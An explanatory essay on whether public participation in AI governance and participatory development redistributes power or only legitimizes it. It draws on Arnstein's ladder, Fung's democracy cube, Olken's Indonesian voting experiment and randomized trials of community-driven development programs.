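# When stakeholder participation in AI governance legitimizes power and when it redistributes it

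## What counts as real influence, and what is only consultation?

Participation in AI governance means that people outside the deciding body take part in a decision about an AI system or policy, whether by answering a survey or casting a binding vote. Governments invite comments on AI bills, city agencies hold hearings on software that scores benefit claims, and AI companies poll their users and appoint outside advisers. Supporters expect participation to move some power from the institutions that build and buy AI to the people it affects. Critics reply that it mostly helps those institutions get their way with less resistance. Planners and sociologists had the same argument about housing and dams decades earlier, and most of the concepts in the AI debate come from them.

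Suppose a welfare agency wants software to select benefit claims for fraud checks. It holds six evening meetings, hears complaints about false accusations, publishes a summary of what people said, and then launches the software. The meetings influenced the agency only if it would have acted differently without them, and nobody in the room could see that. Attendance figures and the summary don't prove influence, because the agency could have produced both without changing its plan. The meetings may still have mattered even though the launch went ahead. Perhaps the agency had planned to stop payments automatically and, after the meetings, left that step to a caseworker.

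### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known attempt to distinguish real participation from imitation came out of American city politics in the 1960s, when everyone involved favored participation but meant different things by it. The federal urban renewal program had cleared so many Black neighborhoods that it was nicknamed "Negro removal". The antipoverty program that followed required "maximum feasible participation" by residents, and in a few cities residents used that phrase to win actual power. For its next program, Model Cities, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) routed the money through city hall and left city councils with the final veto.

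Sherry Arnstein, who had been HUD's chief adviser on citizen participation in the Model Cities program, defined participation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) as a redistribution of power to people excluded from politics and the economy. She ranked eight kinds of participation by how far citizens determined the result.

The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder are nonparticipation. On the first, manipulation, officials seat people on committees in order to educate them or engineer their support. On urban renewal's Citizen Advisory Committees, officials persuaded the citizens, and federal guidelines listed "public relations" among the committees' functions. On the second rung, therapy, officials treat powerlessness as something wrong with the powerless. Arnstein describes a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died of pneumonia and dehydration after a hospital doctor sent them home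 with advice to feed it sugar water. When he complained to the board of the local antipoverty agency, the board invited him to child-care sessions for parents and did not investigate the hospital.

Arnstein calls rungs three to five tokenism, meaning that people get a hearing but no assurance that anyone will heed them. On the third rung, informing, information flows only from officials to residents, often too late for residents to affect the plan. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected resident representatives spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds. Black members pointed out that the city proposed four for the white district and two for theirs. An official answered with a long technical account of costs per square foot, and the meeting endorsed the city's plan.

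On the fourth rung, consultation, officials ask for views but keep the whole decision. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, an official asked 300 residents for a show of hands on each part of a grant proposal they had not helped write, starting with who was for and against a health clinic. An observer compared it to asking who favors motherhood. On the fifth rung, placation, residents get a few seats or a committee of their own and can advise for as long as they like, but officials keep the right to judge whether the advice is feasible.

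Real power starts at the sixth rung, partnership, where residents and officials negotiate and neither side can change the ground rules alone. Delegated power, the seventh, gives residents the dominant say over a particular plan or program. New Haven residents gained this power after the show of hands had helped convince them to demand control. A neighborhood corporation received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and held eleven of the twenty-one seats on the program's board. Citizen control, the top rung, lets residents run a program or institution outright. No Model Cities program could reach it, because the city council always had final approval.

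Arnstein counted about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities as having reached a significant degree of power-sharing, and in all but one of those, residents had forced it. These are an insider's judgments, and the article gives no rule for what counts as significant. But two evaluations from the period had similar findings. HUD's own staff study criticized "policy boards" that made no policy, and OSTI, a private contractor, reported that agency planners did the planning while residents ended up as a rubber stamp.

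Arnstein noted that survey after survey had found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds for small children. Most of the women had answered without knowing their options, and assumed that a small request stood the best chance. Had they known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. Political scientists call this power agenda control. Whoever sets the list of options can ask an honest question, count the answers correctly and still get the result that suits them. For the welfare agency, the equivalent question is whether "do not buy this software" was ever an option.

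### Where the ladder misleads

Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification. She wrote that real programs might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. But the ladder has problems beyond these simplifications, and her own article contains the best evidence of them.

The ladder sorts arrangements by who holds authority, which doesn't always match how much participants affect the outcome. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local storekeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same storekeepers gave credit and cashed welfare checks, so the planners dropped the course and agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighborhood. The residents changed the program through consultation, which the ladder classes as tokenism. OSTI also found the opposite case. Residents with direct responsibility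 for writing plans had so little time and independent technical help that they produced very traditional ones, probably much like those the agencies would have written.

A single scale also doesn't show who the participants are. HUD's staff study found that participating residents came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their consent to a city plan was poor evidence of what the unemployed or the young thought of it. A board with a resident majority would rank high on the ladder even if all those residents came from the same few streets.

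The political scientist Archon Fung made the best-known case for replacing Arnstein's ladder in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006), which credited it as a corrective to naive enthusiasm but called it "obsolete and defective" as an analytic tool. His main complaint was that the ladder both describes how much power people have and implies that more is better, when for some decisions a consultative role suits the public better than full control. He added that planners and theorists had since developed methods, such as choosing participants by lot, that have no place on the ladder. The first complaint applies more to Arnstein's drawing, which puts greater citizen power on higher rungs, than to her article, which lists objections to community control, among them cost, separatism and local "hustlers" who exploit their neighbors, and says that no one should take them lightly.

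Fung replaced the single scale with three, which together make a "democracy cube". The first concerns who takes part: anyone who turns up, people whom organizers have recruited from groups that usually stay away, a random sample, unpaid residents with a strong interest in the matter, or paid representatives of organized groups. The second concerns how they communicate and decide. Most people at a public meeting only listen. Some state a preference, and in a few settings participants study the question and form a view together, or go on to bargain or deliberate toward a joint decision. The third dimension is authority. At the low end participants learn something and affect nothing. Further along they may sway public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them, or make the decision themselves. The common forms of participation differ on all three:

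| Form | Who takes part | What they do | Usual authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | A sample, or whoever replies | State preferences | Advice at most |
| Public hearing or written comments | Anyone who comes or writes | Mostly listen; a few speak | Advice |
| Advisory panel | Usually members the deciding body picks | Discuss and recommend | Advice |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents chosen by lot | Study, deliberate, recommend | Advice |
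| Joint board | Residents or their delegates, with officials | Negotiate | Shared decision |
| Town meeting or binding vote | All eligible people who turn out | Debate, vote | The decision itself |

Four of the six forms carry the same authority and would fall on only one or two rungs of the ladder. The cube shows why their effects can still be very different. An assembly that has studied a question for months can embarrass a government in a way that survey responses cannot. Fung's example is the 9/11 Commission. Congress had asked it only for recommendations, and it drew most of its influence from public support for its report.

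Fung argues that the best position in the cube depends on what has gone wrong. Where officials have misread the public, a representative and well-informed forum can help without formal power. Where they have systematically served the well-off, he thinks participants need direct authority, since such officials typically ignore advice. Fung worked backward from successful cases, so his argument offers some evidence of which designs suit which problems, but not of how often those designs fail.

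Despite this, the ladder is still in use. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) reworked it into four tiers of public say over AI. At the lowest tier, people are consumers who may fill in an optional survey. They place the users of AI systems on the informing or consultation rung at best, and surveys of participatory AI projects can test that judgment.

### Power that doesn't show

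Both schemes start from the official arrangement of seats, rules, and terms of reference. The sociologist Philip Selznick had shown how far that can mislead in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams, distributed fertilizer, and took pride in working through local institutions. Selznick described what he saw there as cooptation, in which an organization takes outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to ward off a threat to its stability or existence.

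Cooptation can be formal or informal. In formal cooptation, an organization that needs the public's consent shares the appearance of authority, and often some of the work, but keeps the decisions. The standard example is the farmers' associations that helped run the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA) fertilizer trials. In informal cooptation, the organization gives up real power to a group strong enough to harm it. It usually does so without announcing it, because an open admission would weaken its claim to be in charge. The TVA gave up power in this way to the region's agricultural establishment (the state farm colleges and the Farm Bureau), which gained such a hold on the agency's farm program that the TVA took its side against other federal agencies.

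A public list of participants may therefore include people with no power and omit those who have it. A researcher who studies only the welfare agency's six evening meetings will miss the lunch at which the software vendor got the audit clause removed. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, a later article on public-sector networks, gives some support to the worry about who gains from such unpublicized ties. It used five years of performance data from 500 organizations and argued that an organization's network partners can lead it to favor its more advantaged clients.

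### Measuring influence against what would have happened

If neither the level of participation nor the list of participants shows how much influence the participants had, influence has to be defined by its effect on the decision. It is the difference between what the deciding body decided and what it would have decided without the participants.

Suppose a city drafts rules for its own use of AI and asks a residents' panel to review them. The panel makes 40 recommendations. The city accepts 24 and announces that it has adopted 60% of what residents asked for. This acceptance rate is accurate, but 18 of the 24 recommendations were already in the draft before the panel first met. The panel can take credit for six changes at most. Four alter only the wording. The other two add a public register of the city's AI systems and a right to have a person review an automated refusal.

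| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 24 ÷ 40 | 60% |
| Influence | (24 − 18) ÷ 40 | 15% |
| Substantive influence | (24 − 18 − 4) ÷ 40 | 5% |

The gap between 60% and 5% can arise without dishonesty. A panel that reads a sensible draft will endorse much of it, and endorsements are easy to accept. But governments tend to publish the 60% figure, and anyone who sees only that figure will badly misjudge the process.

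The lower figures are rough too. They weight every recommendation equally, although a right to human review may matter more than the other 39 together. They also use the earlier draft as a stand-in for what the city would have done without the panel. The city might have added the register anyway because a state law was about to require it, in which case 5% is too high. Officials who know that a panel is coming can also inflate the figure by leaving a few easy items out of the draft to concede later.

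The draft can also hide influence. Suppose the police department wants face recognition in every subway station, but the mayor's staff expect an outcry from the panel and cut the plan to two stations before anyone outside sees it. The panel then recommends none, and the city refuses. The panel appears to have had no influence, even though the expectation of its response removed most of the system. Political scientists call this an anticipated reaction. Officials have reason to claim it happened even when it didn't, and outsiders can't check the claim without dated internal drafts or candid interviews.

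A version made without participants is only occasionally available for comparison, but machine learning sometimes provides one. For *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) worked for two years with 30 community organizations in Montréal on a set of 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces, and used it to retrain an image generator. Residents then judged the retrained model against the original. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favored the retrained model, 300 favored the original and 1,100 were neutral. Mushkani ran the test to evaluate the retraining, but it also measures influence, because the original model is what residents would have had without the exercise. Participation made a difference that residents noticed about half the time and mostly liked when they noticed it. The test does not show whether they gained any say over a city's use of such tools.

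### Legitimation and redistribution in one process

Participants can influence one decision and have no influence on the next. The Denver planners listened, but nothing obliged them to listen again. Participation redistributes power when it lastingly increases participants' ability to set, change, delay or stop decisions against the wishes of those who held power before. It legitimizes power when it makes people more accepting of a decision or of those who make it, whether for good reasons or bad ones.

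An organization is participation-washing when it seeks acceptance by presenting a process as participatory, although participants have little or no influence. The term, modeled on greenwashing, entered the debate about AI in 2020, when Mona Sloane and colleagues warned machine-learning researchers against the practice in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They also worried that people would contribute labor and knowledge to a system and get no control over it. An agency that openly says "we want your views and we will decide" is consulting, not participation-washing.

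A process can both legitimize power and redistribute it, as Philadelphia's Model Cities program did. The city wrote an application of more than 400 pages, called a hasty meeting of community leaders and asked them to endorse it. They refused, and one threatened to mobilize the neighborhood against the application unless residents got time to review it. About two weeks later, they gave officials a substitute section on participation, which Arnstein reports the city sent to HUD word for word. Because the earlier draft exists, we can see their influence by comparing the two versions.

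The city got an application that it could submit without a protest. The residents' organization got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month to pay its own planners and organizers. It also got a rule that no plan could go to the city council until the organization had reviewed it and negotiated any differences. The city agreed to these terms because it needed the residents' consent, and they had shown that they could withhold it. Federal law still gave the council the final decision, and the organization was counting on its neighborhood support to deter a veto.

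## Why do people accept decisions more readily once they have been consulted?

Philadelphia's residents' organization gave its consent in return for seats, money and a right to review plans, but people often settle for much less. Since the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly found that people think a decision is fairer if they had a chance to give their views to whoever made it, even when it goes against them. They call that chance "voice" and the extra acceptance that a fair procedure brings the "fair process effect".

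### What being heard does

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who compared courtroom procedures in the 1970s, attributed the effect to a desire for control. People want to present their case because they hope to sway the verdict. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later added a second motive. An authority that listens treats people as members of the group whose views count, and people value that treatment for its own sake. An agency can satisfy both motives without changing its plan if it listens politely and people still hope to influence the decision.

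Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tried to separate the two motives in a 1990 experiment. An experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students gave their views before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterward, when they could no longer influence it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, which suggests that control matters. But those who spoke afterward still rated it fairer than those who never spoke, and the hope of control can't explain that difference. The stakes were low, though, and someone who has lost a welfare benefit may care less about a polite hearing.

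People may not need to speak to see a decision as fair. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, perceived fairness was associated with having the opportunity to speak, not with using it. If the same holds outside the laboratory, an online comment form that almost nobody fills in could still make a decision look fairer.

Hildreth, Moore and Blader found in 2014 that having a voice also made people think they would get what they wanted. They connect this with a kind of overconfidence in which people overlook that their rivals have the same advantage. If a hearing gives supporters and opponents of the welfare agency's software three minutes each, both sides may leave expecting to win.

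Those hopes can turn against the agency. In the late 1970s the psychologist Robert Folger described a "frustration effect", in which people who repeatedly speak up and keep getting the same bad result come to see their treatment as less fair than people who never had a say do. In a 1979 experiment by Folger and colleagues, having a say backfired when participants learned that a peer also considered the result unfair. Lind and Tyler thought such reactions rare, but their rarity is only partly reassuring, because people resent being ignored only if they notice it. A single refusal looks much the same whether officials weighed the objection or discarded it. People who take part year after year and compare notes are the most likely to notice, so an agency that consults only for show is less likely to provoke resentment if it consults newcomers.

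Consultation can also weaken opposition without changing anyone's sense of fairness. Officials can cite the hearings to a court, a newspaper or a skeptical councilor. Opponents who attended can't as easily claim that nobody asked them, and those who stayed away look unreasonable. A small concession may satisfy the moderates and leave the rest with too few allies. Hearings also take up evenings that opponents could have spent organizing, and they left some campaigners in Detroit exhausted.

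### A field experiment in 49 villages

Laboratory experiments can't show whether the effect holds when people have to live with the result. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) tested this in 49 Indonesian villages. The villages were part of the Kecamatan Development Program, a national program with World Bank funding that paid for small works such as roads, water supplies and irrigation. Each year, every village proposed a general project and a women's project, which only women chose.

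Normally, representatives of the village's hamlets made the choice at two meetings, one for each project. On average, 48 people attended out of a population of 2,200, and most of them were officials, neighborhood heads or representatives of village groups. Olken randomly assigned 32 villages to keep the meetings and 17 to hold a direct vote instead. There, every adult could vote on the general project and every woman on the women's project, and the proposal with the most votes won. Turnout averaged 79%.

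The options were chosen the same way everywhere, with each hamlet nominating one project of each kind. In two of the three provinces, the hamlets had finished their lists before anyone knew which villages would vote. In the third, North Sumatra, they hadn't, and the villages that were going to vote listed more roads, the most popular type of project. The main results there were still much the same as in the other two.

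The vote barely changed the kind of general project that villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the choices in voting villages and 61% in meeting villages, while water and sanitation made up 12% and 13%. But when Olken surveyed villagers afterward, those in the voting villages were clearly happier. The table combines their answers about both projects and gives the effects in points on a 0–100 scale. The last column adjusts for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's own hamlet, and how well it matched the respondent's preferences.

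| Survey question | Effect of holding a vote | Effect after adjusting for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Does the project match your wishes? | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Will it benefit you personally? | +12.6 | +8.5 |
| Will you use it? | +10.6 | +8.1 |
| Was the choice fair? | +6.0 | +4.9 |
| Does it match the people's aspirations? | +5.0 | +3.8 |
| Are you satisfied with the program? | +10.3 | +8.7 |
| Will you contribute labor, money or anything else? | +16.8 | +10.2 |

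The 5.9-point rise in the average answer corresponds to a 21-percentage-point increase in the share of villagers who said that the project matched their wishes "very much" or "somewhat". Getting their favorite type of project raised the same average by 5.5 points, so holding a vote pleased villagers about as much. Villagers mainly promised labor, which 84% offered in the voting villages and 70% in the others. These were only stated intentions, because the study ended before construction began.

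Olken concludes that the voting procedure itself explains most of the effects. Adjusting for the project removes only between a sixth and two-fifths of each one. The differences between men and women also support his conclusion. Both voted on the general project, and both thought the choice was fairer than men and women did in villages that held meetings instead. Only women voted on the women's project, and only their ratings of it rose. Villagers did not become any happier with the president or the village head, so the vote legitimized the program and its decisions but not the people in charge.

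These findings have limits. Forty-nine villages are too few to rule out small changes in project type, and the general projects did move toward smaller and more central hamlets. Side deals may also explain some of the satisfaction. One village head had planned to steer the general project to a hamlet whose support he needed at the next election. When the choice went to a vote, he persuaded another hamlet to back that project by promising to lobby the district later for a road for that hamlet. Villagers in voting villages were 34 percentage points more likely to report being lobbied, although only two survey respondents said that anyone had offered them something directly. The effects were also strongest in the poorest villages. The effect on perceived fairness was about 12 points in a village near the bottom of the sample's range of household spending and roughly zero in one near the top,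 so a city in a rich country might not get the same result.

The vote had more effect on the women's project. It raised the chance that this project would go to the poorest hamlet by 14 percentage points, according to *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods in Indonesia*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. Poor women seem to have gained power, but the types of project also moved closer to what village leaders wanted. The evidence for this shift towards leaders' preferences is only borderline.

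Olken suggests that agenda-setting explains both changes. The vote changed who chose from the list of projects, but not who wrote it. If local leaders dominated the hamlet meetings in poor areas, poor women had to choose between a nearby road and a well too far away to use, so it made sense for them to choose the road. Olken found that the poorest hamlets were 19 percentage points more likely than the richest to nominate a road as the women's project, but the sample was so small that the gap could be due to chance. If the explanation is right, the vote gave poor women more say over where the project was built but little say over what kind of project it was.

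The villagers' votes did settle which proposals went forward, although a forum of several villages then decided which ones got money. The experiment compared these votes with an open meeting, not with a village head who decided alone. It therefore doesn't show how villagers would have reacted to sham consultation, such as a vote that the village head was free to ignore.

Olken's experiment does show that satisfaction is poor evidence of a changed outcome. Someone who saw only the survey answers would think that voting had brought the villages much better general projects. An AI company that publishes its advisers' satisfaction scores as proof of their influence makes the same mistake. Olken also warns that the satisfaction might fade if the choices stayed the same. The experiment was too short to test this, but the economist Katherine Casey's later review of similar programs found little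 lasting change in who made local decisions.

### Public involvement and the acceptance of algorithms

People say they want a part in decisions about government algorithms. In Pennsylvania, 65% of respondents to *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) were concerned that the public would have too little involvement in creating and maintaining these algorithms, although only 8% had known that government used such tools. Expressing concern in a survey takes little effort, however, so these answers are weak evidence of how much people want to take part.

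Two experiments asked more than 3,000 Germans to choose between options. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* (2022), respondents compared pairs of algorithms for predicting burglaries and could also reject both. The algorithms differed in how many burglaries they predicted, what they cost, who could inspect them, and whether the developers involved stakeholders. Researchers can use many such choices to work out how much of one feature people will give up for another.

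Involving stakeholders made people more likely to choose an algorithm, but accuracy mattered much more. Respondents preferred a cheap system that predicted 10 of every 100 burglaries to no system, even with no stakeholder involvement or transparency. They valued letting the police see how the algorithm worked about as much as predicting another four or five burglaries in every hundred. The second experiment, which added an algorithm for predicting skin cancer, had similar results, and stakeholder involvement mattered less than transparency in that experiment.

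The first experiment also varied how much power the stakeholders had. In some versions the developers asked for their opinions, and in others for their consent to the algorithm's use. Respondents showed no sign of valuing one more than the other. But they were only reading about the process, and people whom the police might wrongly target could well care about the difference. Still, the result suggests that an agency that mainly wants public approval can gain as much of it by asking stakeholders for their opinions as by sharing power with them.

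Taking part can also change people's views by teaching them something. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* describes a Deliberative Poll, in which people answer a survey, study and discuss a subject, and then answer again. The participants considered the use of AI in placing refugees, running a welfare-to-work program and deciding on parole. They became more supportive overall as they learned about these uses, and the organizers had a control group for comparison. If the participants' first fears rested on misunderstandings, this may be what good deliberation should do. But briefing materials that dwell on the benefits could also raise support. We can't tell from the rise alone which explanation is right, so a critic of the technology would want to know who wrote the briefing.

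*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of what political scientists call losers' consent, meaning that people accept a decision as legitimate although they wanted a different one. The study concerns AI as a tool for running a consultation. Its 181 participants, all online workers, received proposals on subjects such as hiring and the minimum wage, including one to raise the federal minimum to $30 an hour. Each participant then faced decisions that went against their stated preferences.

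The researchers randomly varied whether participants first talked for about 45 minutes with an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions, and whether they saw an interactive chart. The chart placed other people along a scale of predicted support for each proposal and let participants listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. Participants who used the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more, and thought better of those who disagreed with them. They did not consistently become more curious about the others or more willing to talk to them, and seeing the range of views sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

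The chart gave the losers no more power, but their acceptance still rose. Online workers with nothing at stake may forgive more easily than people whose wages depend on the result, though the finding fits the older laboratory work on voice. Neither this experiment nor the German ones compared people an agency heeded with people it ignored, which is the comparison that matters most for distinguishing real consultation from an imitation of it.

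### When acceptance is deserved

Some democratic theorists think it is reasonable for people to accept a decision more readily after being consulted, even if the decision stays the same. In their view, some people must lose whenever a group disagrees, and a fair hearing followed by an equal vote gives the losers a reason to accept the result that they would not have if an official had decided alone. Olken takes the Indonesian results as support for this view. On this reading, villagers who got the same road they would have got anyway still gained something, because they had chosen it.

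Critics answer that people who feel well treated by a process they cannot influence may stop fighting a decision that harms them, and officials then lose a reason to correct it. The political theorist Carole Pateman, in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), called it "pseudo-participation" when a supervisor who has already made a decision lets workers discuss it so that they will accept it. The students in the 1990 experiment who spoke too late to change the decision were in much the same position, and they rated the procedure fairer.

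Whether participants changed a decision doesn't settle which side is right about a given case. A referendum that confirms the government's plan changes nothing, even though a majority against the plan would have stopped it. People have better reason to accept a decision when different answers from the participants would have changed it. The Indonesian votes meet that condition, since a majority for a well would have produced a proposal for a well, but the welfare agency's six meetings may not.

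It also matters whether people know how much say they have. An agency that openly keeps the decision to itself gives nobody a false reason to accept the result. But if it implies that a plan is still open after signing the contract, people who accept the result for that reason would probably stop accepting it once they saw the contract. The frustration effect suggests that the agency may then be worse off than if it had never asked.

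Even an honest and binding vote justifies accepting only what was on the ballot. The women in Indonesia's poorest hamlets therefore had good reason to accept the location of their project, but less reason to accept the choice of a road.

The critics' worry that consultation weakens opposition is most serious when a decision is hard to reverse. The losers can accept the result for now and keep working against it if they can appeal, or if the agency must put the system to another vote in two years. But if the agency has signed a ten-year contract with no review, they may lose their only chance to stop the system by accepting the result.

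These conditions concern the procedure, so readers cannot tell from participants' ratings whether an agency has met them. For example, a worker who opposed a higher minimum wage may have a good reason to accept a decision to raise it after hearing a recording of a stranger describing having to choose between rent and medicine. But an agency that had decided the result before consulting anyone could play the same recording and might get the same rise in acceptance.

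## Did participatory development projects give poor people more power?

Olken's Indonesian villages belonged to one of the best-known programs of community-driven development (CDD), a form of foreign aid in which a donor gives villages money and lets them decide what to build with it. Supporters hoped CDD would give poor people more power as well as satisfy villagers. *Radical Decentralization* (Casey 2018) quotes a World Bank sourcebook on "the speed and directness with which CDD empowers poor people". Researchers have since tested that claim in large randomized trials, which are rare for other kinds of participation.

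### How community-driven development works

A program usually starts with a village development committee, which villagers elect or otherwise choose. The donor pays facilitators to organize meetings, train the committee and encourage people who normally stay silent. Quotas reserve posts for women and other marginalized groups, and a member of these groups often has to sign off on spending. The village then agrees on a project, such as a well or a school roof, and receives a block grant in installments. Villagers typically have to contribute about a tenth of the cost. In the programs Casey reviewed, grants ranged from about $1 to $8 per person per year. These grants were small, but in Indonesia they roughly doubled the average local government's spending.

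The simpler argument for this arrangement is that villagers know better than officials in a distant ministry whether they need a well or a road. The more ambitious argument is that people learn by doing. A woman who has signed the checks for a latrine should find it easier to speak at the next village meeting, and her neighbors should get used to hearing her. The committee is also expected to continue after the grant ends and take on other work.

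The World Bank put about $85 billion into participatory projects over roughly a decade. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) cites an estimate of $50 billion for community-driven development alone.

### What the trials found

Casey's review covers seven programs, in Afghanistan, Congo, Indonesia, Liberia, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Sudan. Five of these countries were at war or had recently been. Casey pooled four trials that compared villages with and without a program. On average, the programs improved a typical measure of local public goods, such as whether a village had a working well, by 0.12 standard deviations. If villages' scores follow a bell curve, that would move a village from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Household assets, employment and trade improved by a little under half as much.

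These gains are modest, but the programs achieved them cheaply and in places where the state had built very little. No trial has compared the programs with what a local government could have built for the same money. The trials show that a grant with participation is better than nothing, but not how much of the benefit came from the participation.

It is harder to measure whether anyone gained power. Survey answers can mislead, because people who have heard facilitators praise women's leadership for three years know which answers an interviewer wants. So five research teams set up real choices or games with real money and watched what villagers did, mostly after the programs had ended.

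| Country | What the researchers set up | Difference the program made |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | A village meeting to choose between two gifts | None in who attended, who spoke or how the village decided |
| Congo | $1,000 for any village project | None in who took charge, how the village chose or who benefited |
| Afghanistan | Food aid for needy households | Elected councils did better than customary leaders on one of five measures when clearly in charge; results were worse on two of five when they weren't |
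| Liberia | Up to $420 for a project, depending on what residents gave | Residents gave 7.5% more, but only in groups of men and women together |
| Sudan | Games about trust and giving | None |

The tests in Liberia and Sudan measured willingness to cooperate rather than who makes decisions. The other three tests come closer to measuring power, and they showed little sign that the programs had shifted it. Casey doubts that poor measurement explains this, because the teams used such varied methods and household surveys mostly produced the same result.

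Villagers controlled a program's grant while the program lasted. In the Philippines, villages chose projects that matched what households had said they wanted, although rich and poor households had wanted much the same things. But villagers followed the new rules while the money depended on doing so, then went back to the old ones. An evaluator of the Indonesian program called this "requirement satisfaction".

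### Sierra Leone's expensive attempt to change who decides

GoBifo ("Move Forward" in Krio), a development project in Sierra Leone, was a strong test of whether heavy spending on facilitators could change who makes village decisions. The country's chiefs come from hereditary ruling houses, serve for life and largely exclude women and young men from decisions. Some scholars count anger at the chiefs among the causes of the civil war that ended in 2002.

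Casey and colleagues randomly chose 118 villages for the program and 118 for comparison, and followed them from 2005 to 2009. Each program village got $4,667, or about $100 per household. Facilitators had to live in one of the six villages they served and spend about a day a week in each. One of the three signatories on the village bank account had to be a woman, and a village had to show that it was including women and young people before it received the next installment. Block grants took 47% of the budget, and the rest went to organizing and oversight (30% for training and planning, 14% for management and 9% for monitoring).

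The money reached the villages and did some good. Program villages were 21 percentage points more likely to have a working latrine than comparison villages, where the rate was 46%. Program villages also had about 30% more petty traders and were far more likely to have a development committee and a bank account.

To find out whether anything else had changed, the researchers offered each village a gift of either salt or batteries and discreetly watched how it chose. On average, 25 women came to the meeting and two spoke. Women spoke no more often in program villages than in the others. In two villages, the chief chose in under a minute without asking anyone. The researchers also handed out discount vouchers for building materials, which a village could use only if it raised its own money. Sixty-two program villages used them, compared with 64 of the others.

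Across 155 measures of decision-making, trust and collective action, the average effect was 0.028 standard deviations, and the margin of error makes an average effect much above 0.07 unlikely. A trial of this size would probably have detected a moderate shift in power.

The most plausible explanation is that traditional leaders kept control of the new committees. In both groups of villages, men chaired about 88% of the committees, and 52% of the chairs were chiefs or elders. The quotas did put more women in the treasurer's post (57% against 31%). GoBifo had never set out to sideline the chiefs. It worked through them, which left them in charge but may have got the latrines built faster.

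The same leaders took little for themselves. The researchers gave every village a large tarpaulin and returned unannounced five months later. Of the villages that had used it, 86% had used it for a public purpose, such as drying rice. In fewer than 3% of villages, someone had patched a private roof with it. The vast majority of villages kept it at the chief's house. A local elite can therefore control decisions without capturing the benefits, and an evaluator who checks only who benefited will miss that control.

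The trial also warns against relying on self-evaluation. Casey and colleagues agreed on their hypotheses with the program's staff before it began, and fixed the exact measures before they analyzed the final data. They show that by picking among their 334 outcomes, they could have written two contradictory accounts of GoBifo's effect on village institutions, both wrong. The World Bank's own evaluation had no registered plan and found more positive effects, according to *A pre-analysis plan example*, a teaching page from BITSS, a group that promotes research transparency. Nobody can tell whether selective reporting explains the difference.

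Four years may be too short a time to change hereditary rule. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) followed up 11 years after the launch and found that large gains in public goods and market activity had lasted. This time there were also modest positive effects on institutions. The earlier verdict therefore looks slightly too pessimistic, although the program still delivered less than local policymakers had expected. *Skill versus Voice in Local Development* (2023), by the same team, reports another experiment in Sierra Leone, in which villages competed for infrastructure grants. Villages did better when the researchers nudged them to hand the work to their most skilled residents than when the chief ran it as usual. Attempts to bring more people into the decision had little effect.

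### Quotas and elections in Congo and Afghanistan

The program in Congo provided much less facilitation, with only four days of technical training in its first phase. The researchers randomly varied whether a committee had to have as many women as men. The rule raised women's share of the seats from 31% to 47%. It didn't change which projects villages chose, what people thought of women's leadership, or how villages handled the later gift of $1,000.

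The Afghan program went further than the others in changing who held office. Villagers voted by secret ballot for councils made up equally of men and women, in places where custom kept women out of public gatherings. A trial in 500 villages tracked 82 outcomes for women, and about a third of them improved at least marginally, far more than chance would produce. Girls attended school about a quarter of a day more each week, and more women said they had voted in parliamentary elections. But the average effect was tiny, about 3% of a standard deviation, and women did not think the councils represented them any better.

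Some Afghan villages chose their projects by referendum, while in others the council decided after a consultative meeting. Voting reduced elite men's influence over the type of project and moved projects farther from the headman's house. In Indonesia, voting barely changed the type of general project. Voting may matter more where elites start with more control.

The new councils could also do harm. When the researchers distributed food aid without making clear whether the council or the customary leaders were in charge, embezzlement was worse than in villages without a council. Having two rival authorities seems to have made it easier for both to steal.

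Casey and colleagues compare these results with India's village councils, where the law reserves seats for women and disadvantaged castes. Those quotas did shift public spending toward what these groups wanted. They attribute this to the councils' permanent place in the state and sizable budgets, which give a reserved seat real power. GoBifo's quotas gave women a part in running a single grant.

### Why participation from above needs help from above

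*Localizing Development* (Mansuri and Rao, 2013), the World Bank's review of this field, distinguishes organic participation, which people organize themselves, from induced participation, which a government or donor sets up. Donors tend to expect induced participation to achieve what social movements achieve through organic participation. *Rethinking Participatory Development* (de Gramont, 2013) describes this as a paradox, because officials have to encourage people from the top down to stand up to those in power, who may include the officials' own colleagues.

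Mansuri and Rao also found that people who take part tend to be richer, better educated, better connected and more often male than those who don't. Later evidence supports their finding on gender. *A bombshell Evaluation of Community Driven Development* (Green, 2018) summarizes the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation's review of 25 evaluations, which found that many villagers had heard of the programs, but few went to meetings and fewer spoke. Women were half as likely as men to know that a program existed.

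Many reformers turned to villages to get around weak or corrupt governments. Mansuri and Rao concluded that this was often a mistake, because power can be as unequal in a village as in a capital, and local elites often capture most of a program's benefits. The GoBifo tarpaulins show that capture isn't inevitable, but someone outside the village has to be able to check the accounts and overrule a local boss. Mansuri and Rao therefore recommend a "sandwich", in which citizens press local officials from below while the central government presses them from above.

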